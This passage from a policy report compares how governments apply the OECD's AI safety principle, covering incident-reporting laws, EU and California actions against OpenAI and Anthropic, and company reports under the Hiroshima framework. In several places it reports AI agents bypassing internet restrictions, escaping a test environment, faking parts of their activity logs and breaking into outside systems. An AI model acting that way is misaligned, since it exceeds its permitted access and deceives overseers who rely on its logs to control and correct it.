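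This is a much better trigger than California's. It would probably have covered what OpenAI's staff saw in late May, because the agents had already bypassed the restrictions on their internet access. The Claude break-ins are a less clear fit. Anthropic had told the models to attack targets it described as simulated, and had mistakenly connected them to the internet, so it is debatable whether the models compromised a control or went through a gap that Anthropic had left. A reporting law could avoid this argument by also covering any unauthorised entry into an outside system, whatever the cause.

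Under the practices, developers should also preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, find root causes, write after-action reports and strengthen controls before resuming operation. The practices provide channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies. These measures match several of GovAI's recommendations, but companies can ignore them without penalty. Hoefer also notes that a frank account of what engineers knew is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A voluntary scheme does little to ease the worry that such an account will be used against the company.

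### Investigations in Brussels and a lawsuit in California

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, three weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In October it sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor their models' use.

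The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg's sources as reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would be one way for the Commission to act despite the research exemption. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions.

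Australia's prime minister said the direct effects of the Medicare breach were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). In the United States, 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

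California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Because SB 53 had not applied to the attack, the suit relies on much older, more general law. Bonta accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation for each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only 400,000 dollars, so the orders and the profits probably matter more.

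The complaint also contains the most damaging evidence about voluntary disclosure. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. If the figures are right, the public had heard of about a third of the incidents at most. Bonta's office had announced its investigation in September and subpoenaed the company at the end of that month. The investigation thus gave the state information that it had not received under its reporting law, although no court has tested the allegation yet.

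OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its statement, quoted in the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), pointed to its published technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that deviate from the company's instructions or goals. The other companies' break-ins support its point that the problem is general, but the reply does not address the allegation about undisclosed incidents.

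OpenAI has also asked California to toughen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

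## What companies report about their own practice

Governments can also ask companies to describe their safety practices before anything goes wrong. Under the Hiroshima reporting framework, organisations voluntarily answer a standard questionnaire on how they manage AI risks, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. The reports cover much of Principle 1.4, including testing and incidents.

### The code and the questionnaire

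The framework began with the G7, a group of seven large democracies, whose leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in Japan in May 2023. That December, G7 ministers adopted a policy package that included a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the code's 11 recommended actions, which include reducing risks throughout the AI system lifecycle and reporting on them publicly. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how companies apply the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025.

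The questionnaire has seven themes:

- identifying and evaluating risks, including by testing
- managing risks and keeping information secure
- publishing what systems can and cannot do
- organisational governance and incident management
- labelling and tracing AI-generated content
- research and investment in safety
- benefits for people and society

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions, all but one with free-text answers. Companies could choose how much to write and whether to cover one model or the whole firm, so their answers were hard to compare.

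The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, several questions now combine tick-box answers with a description, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each carries it out. The OECD (2026) explained at the launch that the new version also separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It covers AI agents and is simpler for small firms to complete.

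### Who took part

The OECD published 25 reports in 2025. Organisations submitted another 31 between June and September 2026, and four more reports appeared in November. The OECD list of submissions gives each organisation's country:

| Country | 2025 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 7 |
| United States | 7 | 6 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| France | 0 | 9 |
| Others | 7 | 5 |

The number of reports from France rose from zero to nine in the year it chaired the G7, and Japan, which started the process, had the most reports in the first round. Encouragement from a company's own government therefore seems to matter a good deal.

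OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both rounds, but Meta and xAI have never taken part. Amazon, which reported in October 2025, and Mistral AI both pledged to use the new version but had not done so by late November 2026. Only about 20 of the more than 50 organisations that pledged in May had reported. More may report, because the OECD will include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are not eligible, because participants must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or its AI partnership, or that has signed the AI Recommendation.

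Many participants do not build frontier models, including the Paris transport operator RATP, several consultancies and a South Korean preparatory school. Because the reports come from a mixed group of volunteers, percentages calculated from them are a poor guide to what the largest developers do.

### What the organisations report

The first questionnaire relied on free text, so the first round produced mostly descriptions rather than percentages. The OECD analysed 20 of the reports and found that many organisations use adversarial testing such as red-teaming. Developers of highly capable models also set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole.

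Bogen and colleagues read 24 of the reports and found differences by type of company. Telecommunications and IT services firms mostly handled AI through their existing security, ethics and legal review procedures, and said little about risks specific to AI. Smaller developers often gave detailed answers on testing but sparse ones on governance. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores that would show how well their systems performed.

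The second round gives firmer figures on AI agents, which the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026) reports:

| Reported practice | Organisations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Build or deploy AI agents | 26 of 31 | 84% |
| Have specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 of 26 | 77% |
| Describe how lifecycle risk management covers agents | 16 of 26 | 62% |
| Assess the whole system, including an agent's tools, data and surroundings | 8 of 26 | 31% |

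The last figure is the most worrying, because the damage an agent can do depends largely on its tools and connections, as in the 2026 break-ins. Some of the other 18 organisations may assess the whole system without saying so. For those that don't, cost is probably not the main obstacle, because one of the eight that described doing so is a firm with fewer than ten employees. It checks which tools each AI product can reach and what the product could do without a person acting.

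### OpenAI's answers and Principle 1.4

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), from the first reporting round, is one of the more detailed submissions by a frontier developer. The table compares its answers with the requirements of Principle 1.4.

| Principle 1.4 | OpenAI's answer in April 2025 | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Systems work properly under misuse and adverse conditions | People and software try to make models misbehave before release | Published test reports, and the outside testers' own accounts |
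| No unreasonable safety risk | A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them before further development | The published rating, but not whether the safeguards are sufficient |
| No unreasonable security risk | Strict limits on access to unreleased weights, a team for insider threats, and an outside audit at least once a year | Whether an audit took place, if OpenAI or the auditor confirms it |
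| Override, repair or decommissioning | Retraining and new safeguards when tests reveal a problem | Published changes to a model |

The answers on testing are the easiest to check. OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had examined its GPT-4o model before launch. It also named METR and Apollo Research as outside evaluators of its o1 model and pointed to a published document with their findings. A journalist or an official could ask either organisation what it had tested and how much access it had. But the number of testers measures only effort, and OpenAI gave no failure rate, so readers cannot tell from its answer whether GPT-4o worked properly under attack.

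OpenAI's answers on incidents are much harder to check. The company wrote that it logs "significant reported incidents", reviews their root causes and keeps the records for audits. It also wrote that it tells regulators where the law requires it, and publishes some incidents with a broader impact. The report does not define "significant", set a deadline for disclosure or give the number of incidents. The answer is therefore consistent with few incidents or many, and with California's allegation that OpenAI left most of its incidents undisclosed.

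OpenAI also wrote that it tests some unreleased models in environments with restricted access, audit logs and security monitoring. Fifteen months later, its agents escaped from a test environment and faked parts of their activity logs. A reader of the report could not have judged how well those controls would work. The 2025 answer may still have been accurate, since both the models and the environments had changed by the time of the escape.

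The first questionnaire had no question about shutting down or withdrawing a system, although the OECD had added a clause on this to Principle 1.4 nine months before the launch. A company could therefore answer all 39 questions without explaining who can stop a model or how long that would take.

Other developers wrote less. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) referred readers to the company's website for all eight questions on risk management and security. Anthropic's report is 10 pages long and Microsoft's is 60, according to the annex by Bogen and colleagues. Links save a company from writing the same thing twice, but if the company later edits the linked page, the report on the OECD's site no longer shows what the company originally claimed.

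### Outside checks on company statements

Some independent groups check companies' disclosures against a fixed list of what they should disclose. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, looked for Anthropic's framework for reporting serious incidents and recorded "No information found". Seven months earlier, Anthropic had answered the OECD's questions on incidents mainly with links to its website. The company may have had internal procedures, but it had not published enough for an outsider to find them.

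OpenAI told the OECD that its published model documents contain appropriate information about data sources, but only at a high level because of trade secrets. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data for its o3 and o4-mini models. The document it quotes mentions only public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and trainers. OpenAI and the Stanford researchers agree on the facts but disagree on how much detail is enough.

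Both checks measure disclosure, and a company can disclose a lot and still behave badly. Comparing a company's report with its conduct requires internal information, such as test logs, incident records or staff interviews. In 2026, that information came mostly from investigations after a failure. The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI could make the comparison earlier, if their agreements let them examine the practices the companies describe to the OECD.

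### Due diligence along the supply chain

The questionnaire deals mainly with an organisation's own practices. The OECD's separate Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI covers harm that involves suppliers and customers, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the questionnaire as aligned with that guidance. The guidance uses a method the OECD already recommends to multinational companies in industries such as mining and clothing. Under this method, a company adopts a policy, looks for harm in its own work and business relationships, prevents or reduces that harm, tracks and reports the results, and helps to put right any damage it has caused or contributed to.

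Under this method, a company's responsibility depends on how it is involved in the harm. A company that causes harm should stop and provide a remedy. One that contributes to harm should stop contributing, help with the remedy and press the others involved to change. If a company is only linked to the harm through a product or business partner, it should use its influence to reduce the harm but does not have to provide the remedy itself.

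If a vendor's hiring tool underrates women because of how the vendor trained it, the vendor has caused the harm or contributed to it. So has an employer that ignores warnings and keeps using the rankings. The company that supplied the language model inside the tool may only be linked to the harm. It could require the vendor to fix the tool as a condition of further access. If it knows about the problem for a long time and does nothing, its inaction may begin to count as contributing to the harm.

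This division covers companies that the EU AI Act's categories of provider and deployer can miss, such as data suppliers and investors. It is also less predictable, because a company may not know how much responsibility it has until someone works out how the harm arose. The guidance is not legally binding. Governments that follow the OECD's wider guidelines for multinational companies must maintain an office that hears complaints and offers mediation. A rejected applicant could complain to that office, but the office cannot fine the vendor or order it to change the tool.

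### What the reports are worth

Supporters expect a common questionnaire to reduce duplicate work. Paula Goldman of Salesforce, which has reported in both rounds, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that countries' differing definitions of risk and transparency make compliance harder. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared version 2.0 of the questionnaire with the EU AI Act and its code of practice. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, 80 percent of the questions cover matters that the EU rules also address, and 58 percent of those, or about 46 percent of the whole questionnaire (0.80 × 0.58), align strongly or partly with the EU requirements.

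A company that has already done its EU paperwork can reuse much of it in a Hiroshima report. A Hiroshima report saves less work on EU paperwork, because the OECD warns that taking part in the scheme does not count as compliance with any other framework. For companies under the EU code, the main benefit of the scheme is that anyone can read their Hiroshima reports, whereas their model reports go to the AI Office.

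Reporting can also improve a company's own work. Bogen and colleagues found that the process helped organisations clarify who is responsible for what, notice gaps and bring scattered policies together. The Brookings Institution published the study, and its donors include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted first-round reports. One author has since joined Amazon. These ties are a reason for some caution about the study's praise, but less about its criticisms, which are unwelcome to the same companies.

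The main weakness is that nobody has to verify the answers. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations attest that their information is accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD checks that they are eligible, have answered every question and have supplied working links, but not whether the answers are true. It can remove an organisation from its list for inaccurate information or for conduct that does not match the report, but it does not look for such conduct itself and so relies on a journalist, regulator or employee to expose it. An answer as general as OpenAI's on incidents also gives the OECD little to compare with a company's conduct.

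Companies have reasons to keep the answers general. Bogen and colleagues note that firms may resist closer comparison if it would expose their weaknesses. They also note that participants interviewed by University of Tokyo researchers objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports. But without comparison, a careful company gains little from reporting, because its customers cannot tell it apart from a careless one. Bogen and colleagues recommend adding quantitative measures, identifying which parts of a report an outsider has audited, and separating current practices from planned ones. They also suggest requiring an update after a major incident instead of waiting for the next annual report.

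Governments could act on some of this without the OECD. A public body buying a hiring tool could ask bidders for a Hiroshima report, the number of incidents in the past year, the failure rates from their latest tests and the name of whoever checked the figures. Making the winning bidder's answers part of the contract would let the buyer seek damages or end the contract if those answers proved false.

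## How far governments have carried out the commitment, and where they differ

Principle 1.4 describes how AI systems should behave, but most of the evidence on whether Adherents have carried it out concerns what governments have written. A country's AI systems could be unreliable despite an exemplary statute, or its companies could be careful without one.

Evidence about the systems themselves is hard to interpret. In a speech that appears in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026), the OECD's Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, said that the number of AI incidents and hazards reported in the media rose from an average of 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025. But AI use also grew quickly. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* cites OECD figures showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7 percent in 2023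 to 20.2 percent in 2025. With more systems in use and more journalists writing about them, reported incidents could increase even if the average system became safer. Better test scores would not be conclusive either, because systems don't always behave in use as they did in evaluations. Anyone judging Adherents therefore has to rely mainly on their policies.

### The OECD's own record

The earliest survey, conducted in 2020 by a G20 task force on the digital economy, collected examples of national AI policies and found that few emphasised accountability or robustness, security and safety. Many emphasised research, skills and the digital ecosystem. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a policy group, welcomed the survey in its commentary *OECD Report Examines Implementation of AI Principles*, but warned that such surveys rely heavily on what countries report about themselves.

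The OECD's first implementation report, in 2021, covered only the five recommendations to governments, so it did not assess Principle 1.4. Its 2023 report gave policy examples for all ten principles, taken from what countries had submitted by May of that year. The OECD intended these examples to help policymakers learn from one another, not as a judgment of whether countries had done enough.

In its 2024 report to the Council, the OECD concluded that the evidence "indicates progress" on Principle 1.4. It gave three groups of examples:

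- impact assessments for government systems in Canada and Mexico
- work on data records in Türkiye and the United States
- laws on self-driving cars in Austria, Denmark, Germany, Japan, Lithuania and the United Kingdom

This is weak support for a general finding. The report uses the same phrase about progress for all ten principles, so it doesn't show whether governments have done better on safety than on, say, research funding. The data records are about traceability, which the same report proposed moving to Principle 1.5. Türkiye's project was still in preparation. A law on self-driving cars may do as much to allow them onto the road as to make them safe. None of the examples covers protecting AI systems from attack.

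The OECD's figures also don't show how far governments have carried out Principle 1.4. By January 2024 its policy database held 850 initiatives from Adherents. The report gives totals for several principles, including about 290 initiatives on research and 400 on the digital ecosystem, but none for Principle 1.4. In reply to an OECD questionnaire, some governments said their main difficulty was turning such broad principles into practical measures, and some asked for a way to monitor progress, with benchmarks. Participation was uneven, with only 17 respondents choosing the main opportunities of generative AI and seven choosing the main risks, at a time when there were 46 Adherents besides the EU.

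### What the OECD.AI Index measures

The OECD published an index of national AI policy in February 2026. Cormann presented it as a tool for assessing progress on the Recommendation, and in the foreword to the technical paper the OECD (2026) also describes it as a measure of implementation. But its 28 indicators follow the five recommendations to governments in Section 2, not the principles in Section 1, which include Principle 1.4 on robustness, security and safety.

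The Index has no score for Principle 1.4 because none of its five headings is about safety. The closest is the policy and governance environment, where any indicator that reflected safety rules would count towards a country's governance score. A government could score well through research, computing capacity and training without requiring anyone to test an AI system.

The scores also predate most of the duties now in force. They cover 2023 and 2024 and differ widely between countries, according to the Ukrainian summary in the National Repository of Academic Texts' *ОЕСР* (2026). South Korea's act and California's frontier law, for example, took effect in January 2026. However, the Index is modular, so the OECD could add indicators for Principle 1.4. Useful ones might record whether an authority can order an unsafe system off the market and how many systems it inspected in the previous year.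 The number of incident reports would be a poor choice, because a country with a working reporting system would look worse than one without.

The OECD also offers governments a policy toolkit that helps them map their own policies and find examples from abroad. As Russo, O'Connor and colleagues (2026) explain in *From dialogue to delivery*, the toolkit is not meant to rank countries. Officials at workshops in Bangkok wanted it to help them decide what to do first. Outsiders therefore cannot use it to see which governments have fallen behind.

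### Counting the rules

Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation, has made the most detailed attempt to compare the rules themselves. Its team read 11 rulebooks from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the United States, labelled every provision by the kind of requirement it contained, and matched each kind to an OECD principle (Fritz and Giardini, 2024, *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles*).

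Digital Policy Alert (2024) found 74 kinds of requirement, which appeared 744 times across the rulebooks. Only three kinds appeared in all seven jurisdictions: data protection, non-discrimination and the disclosure of technical documentation. None of these is a duty to test an AI system, protect it against attack or stop it when it misbehaves. More than a third of the 74 kinds appeared in only one or two jurisdictions.

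Governments gave safety similar weight. Fritz and Giardini matched about 20 percent of requirements to Principle 1.4 across the jurisdictions. But the governments pursued safety by different means, drawing on six areas of policy.

These shares measure how often the rules mention a subject. Seven jurisdictions and 74 kinds of requirement allow at most 518 combinations (74 × 7), so the total of 744 must include repeats within a jurisdiction. A country that mentions testing in five places will have a higher count for testing than one with a single strict rule.

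In their later study of Principle 1.4, Giardini and colleagues called the national rules a "patchwork". They compared five kinds of requirement in detail: system safety, data security, testing, prohibition, and registration or licensing. For all five, they found differences even between jurisdictions with the same requirement on paper. The EU and Canada, for example, both require tests, but only Canada generally requires outside review above the lowest impact level.

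The results also depend on how the researchers match requirements to principles. When Giardini and Fritz adjusted their matching to the 2024 revision, the share for accountability rose by 8 percent to 32 percent, and by 16 percent in Canada and the United States. The shares for Principle 1.4 and other principles fell.

Much of the study is now out of date, including its exact counts, but its finding that governments pursue the same aim through different duties still holds. The study compared binding Chinese regulations with voluntary American guidance and with rules that were not yet in force. President Trump revoked one of the three American texts, President Biden's executive order on AI, in January 2025. South Korea passed its act in December 2024, the EU has amended its own, and California and New York have adopted laws on frontier AI.

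### The duties side by side

The table compares AI-specific measures for the main duties that governments derive from Principle 1.4. "Voluntary" includes official guidance and government tests that a company may decline. "Absent" means there is no AI-specific measure, although general law on products, data or cybersecurity may still apply. Stopping a system includes an authority's power to order a correction or withdrawal. The table leaves out China, which is not an Adherent.

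| Rules | Test or assess risk | Secure | Monitor | Stop or withdraw | Report incidents | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, frontier models | Binding | Binding | Voluntary | Binding | Binding | In force |
| South Korea, high-impact AI | Binding | Absent | Voluntary | Binding | Absent | In force, without fines |
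| South Korea, frontier models | Binding | Absent | Binding | Binding | Absent | In force, without fines |
| California and New York, frontier models | Binding | Binding | Binding | Absent | Binding | January 2026 and January 2027 |
| US federal agencies' own use | Binding | Absent | Binding | Binding | Absent | In force |
| US companies, federal guidance | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Available |
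| Canadian federal departments' own use | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding | Absent | In force |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Absent | Absent | Available |
| Japan | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Absent | Available |

The labels "binding" and "voluntary" each cover a wide range of requirements. In California, testing, security and monitoring are binding in the sense that a large developer must publish its own methods and follow them, so how much it has to do depends on how demanding those methods are. Monitoring of frontier models counts as voluntary in the EU because the details are in the code of practice, although the AI Act itself requires providers to keep systemic risks under control.

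All ten rows have at least a voluntary measure on testing or risk assessment, and seven have a binding one. Incident reporting is binding in only three rows and absent from six. This pattern fits the wording of Principle 1.4, which supports testing more clearly than reporting. It also means many governments ask for evidence before release but have no regular way to learn whether it was right.

**Laws passed and laws in force.** The EU's row for high-risk systems is the only one with five binding duties, and those duties do not yet apply because legislators agreed in 2026 to delay them. Of the 46 countries that had signed the Recommendation by the OECD's 2024 list, 24 were EU members. A survey that counted laws passed would therefore count more than half of the signatories as having comprehensive binding rules because of one regulation, even though vendors of hiring tools, for example, do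 not have to meet its main duties yet.

Cullen International's *Global trends in AI regulation* (2026) compares rules, penalties and significant enforcement actions across 14 jurisdictions. The agent break-ins of 2026 had not led to a penalty under any of the laws in the table by early December. California's lawsuit relied on older law, and the European Commission was still preparing its investigations.

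**Frontier models and ordinary systems.** The EU, South Korea and California all have duties in force for frontier models. Among the rules in the table, only South Korea's already place binding duties on ordinary AI in private use, and the ministry isn't yet imposing fines. Frontier rules are easier to introduce because they cover few companies, and the possible harm is greater. But they apply to only a small share of the systems within Principle 1.4, and most people are more likely to encounter a faulty hiring or credit tool than a stolen frontier model.

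**Public and private use.** The American and Canadian governments regulate their own use of AI more strictly than companies' use. A US federal agency that screens job applicants with AI has binding duties. For a private employer using the same tool, federal guidance on AI safety is voluntary, although discrimination law and some local rules still apply. Starting with government makes sense because people claiming a benefit cannot choose another provider. The EU also sets a compliance deadline for older systems intended for public authorities, but not for those sold to private employers.

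**Countries with and without a testing institute.** *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, lists AI safety institutes or their equivalents in the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. South Korea also has one. The United Kingdom and Japan have expert testers, but no AI-specific law that requires companies to let them examine a model. The EU has both a law and technical staff. Governments with neither have to rely on companies' own evidence or on foreign test results, which may not cover their languages or the ways people there use AI. They can still regulate hiring tools and medical software through existing authorities, but most of them probably can't test frontier models unless they share an institute.

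### Intended variety or gaps

The OECD Recommendation asks governments for flexible policies that focus on outcomes, and the OECD did not expect every Adherent to adopt the same law. For example, a British medicines regulator and a European conformity assessment could each make diagnostic software safe. Singapore combines existing law with voluntary guidance and testing, and Russo and colleagues describe how the country revises its approach as it learns more.

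Local conditions can justify such differences. According to the South Korean newspaper Herald Business, Japan's light-touch act suits a business culture that values safety and compliance, but may leave individuals less well protected. The same guidelines might achieve little in a country where companies ignore official advice.

Fritz and Giardini point out that variety also allows governments to learn from one another's experiments. This requires someone to compare the results. The EU and South Korea will soon regulate the same hiring tools differently, and a useful comparison would cover how many faulty decisions the tools make under each system and how quickly vendors correct them. The OECD's survey collects policies, and its Index does not score safety. Governments that copy each other's laws without figures on results cannot tell which ones work.

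Critics worry about what differences between national rules will cost companies. Companies already struggle with conflicting rules on cross-border data transfers, and Digital Policy Alert expects the problem to be worse for AI because rules can diverge in each of the ten policy areas involved. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) adds that a single AI decision can break several laws at once and bring a penalty under each. It also found that regulators describe the structure of a risk assessment in detail but give too little guidance on how to carry one out, leaving companies to work out the practical steps themselves.

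A vendor that sells its hiring tool in the EU, in South Korea and to an American federal agency would have to prepare documents for three regulatory systems. It could still use one well-designed set of tests for all three, provided it recorded the methods fully and included applicants from each market. Most of the unavoidable duplication is therefore in paperwork and legal advice. A large company can afford this more easily than a small one, which may stay out of a market instead.

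Duplicate costs and gaps in reporting need different remedies. If governments accepted each other's test results, vendors would save money, but California would still not hear about stolen model weights until someone had been hurt. A minimum reporting duty in every country would close that gap, but it would add paperwork unless the forms matched. The OECD's incident framework is a reasonable compromise because it provides common questions and lets each country fit its response to its own law. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) proposes a shared taxonomy for AI rules in general, which would help a government see which duties it lacks without adopting another country's statute.

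The OECD recommends flexibility over methods, but a policy that concentrates on outcomes still needs a stated outcome and someone who checks whether companies achieve it. British medicines regulation has both for diagnostic software. The United Kingdom falls short on frontier models, because a developer can decline a government test and no authority has a general duty to check its model in another way.
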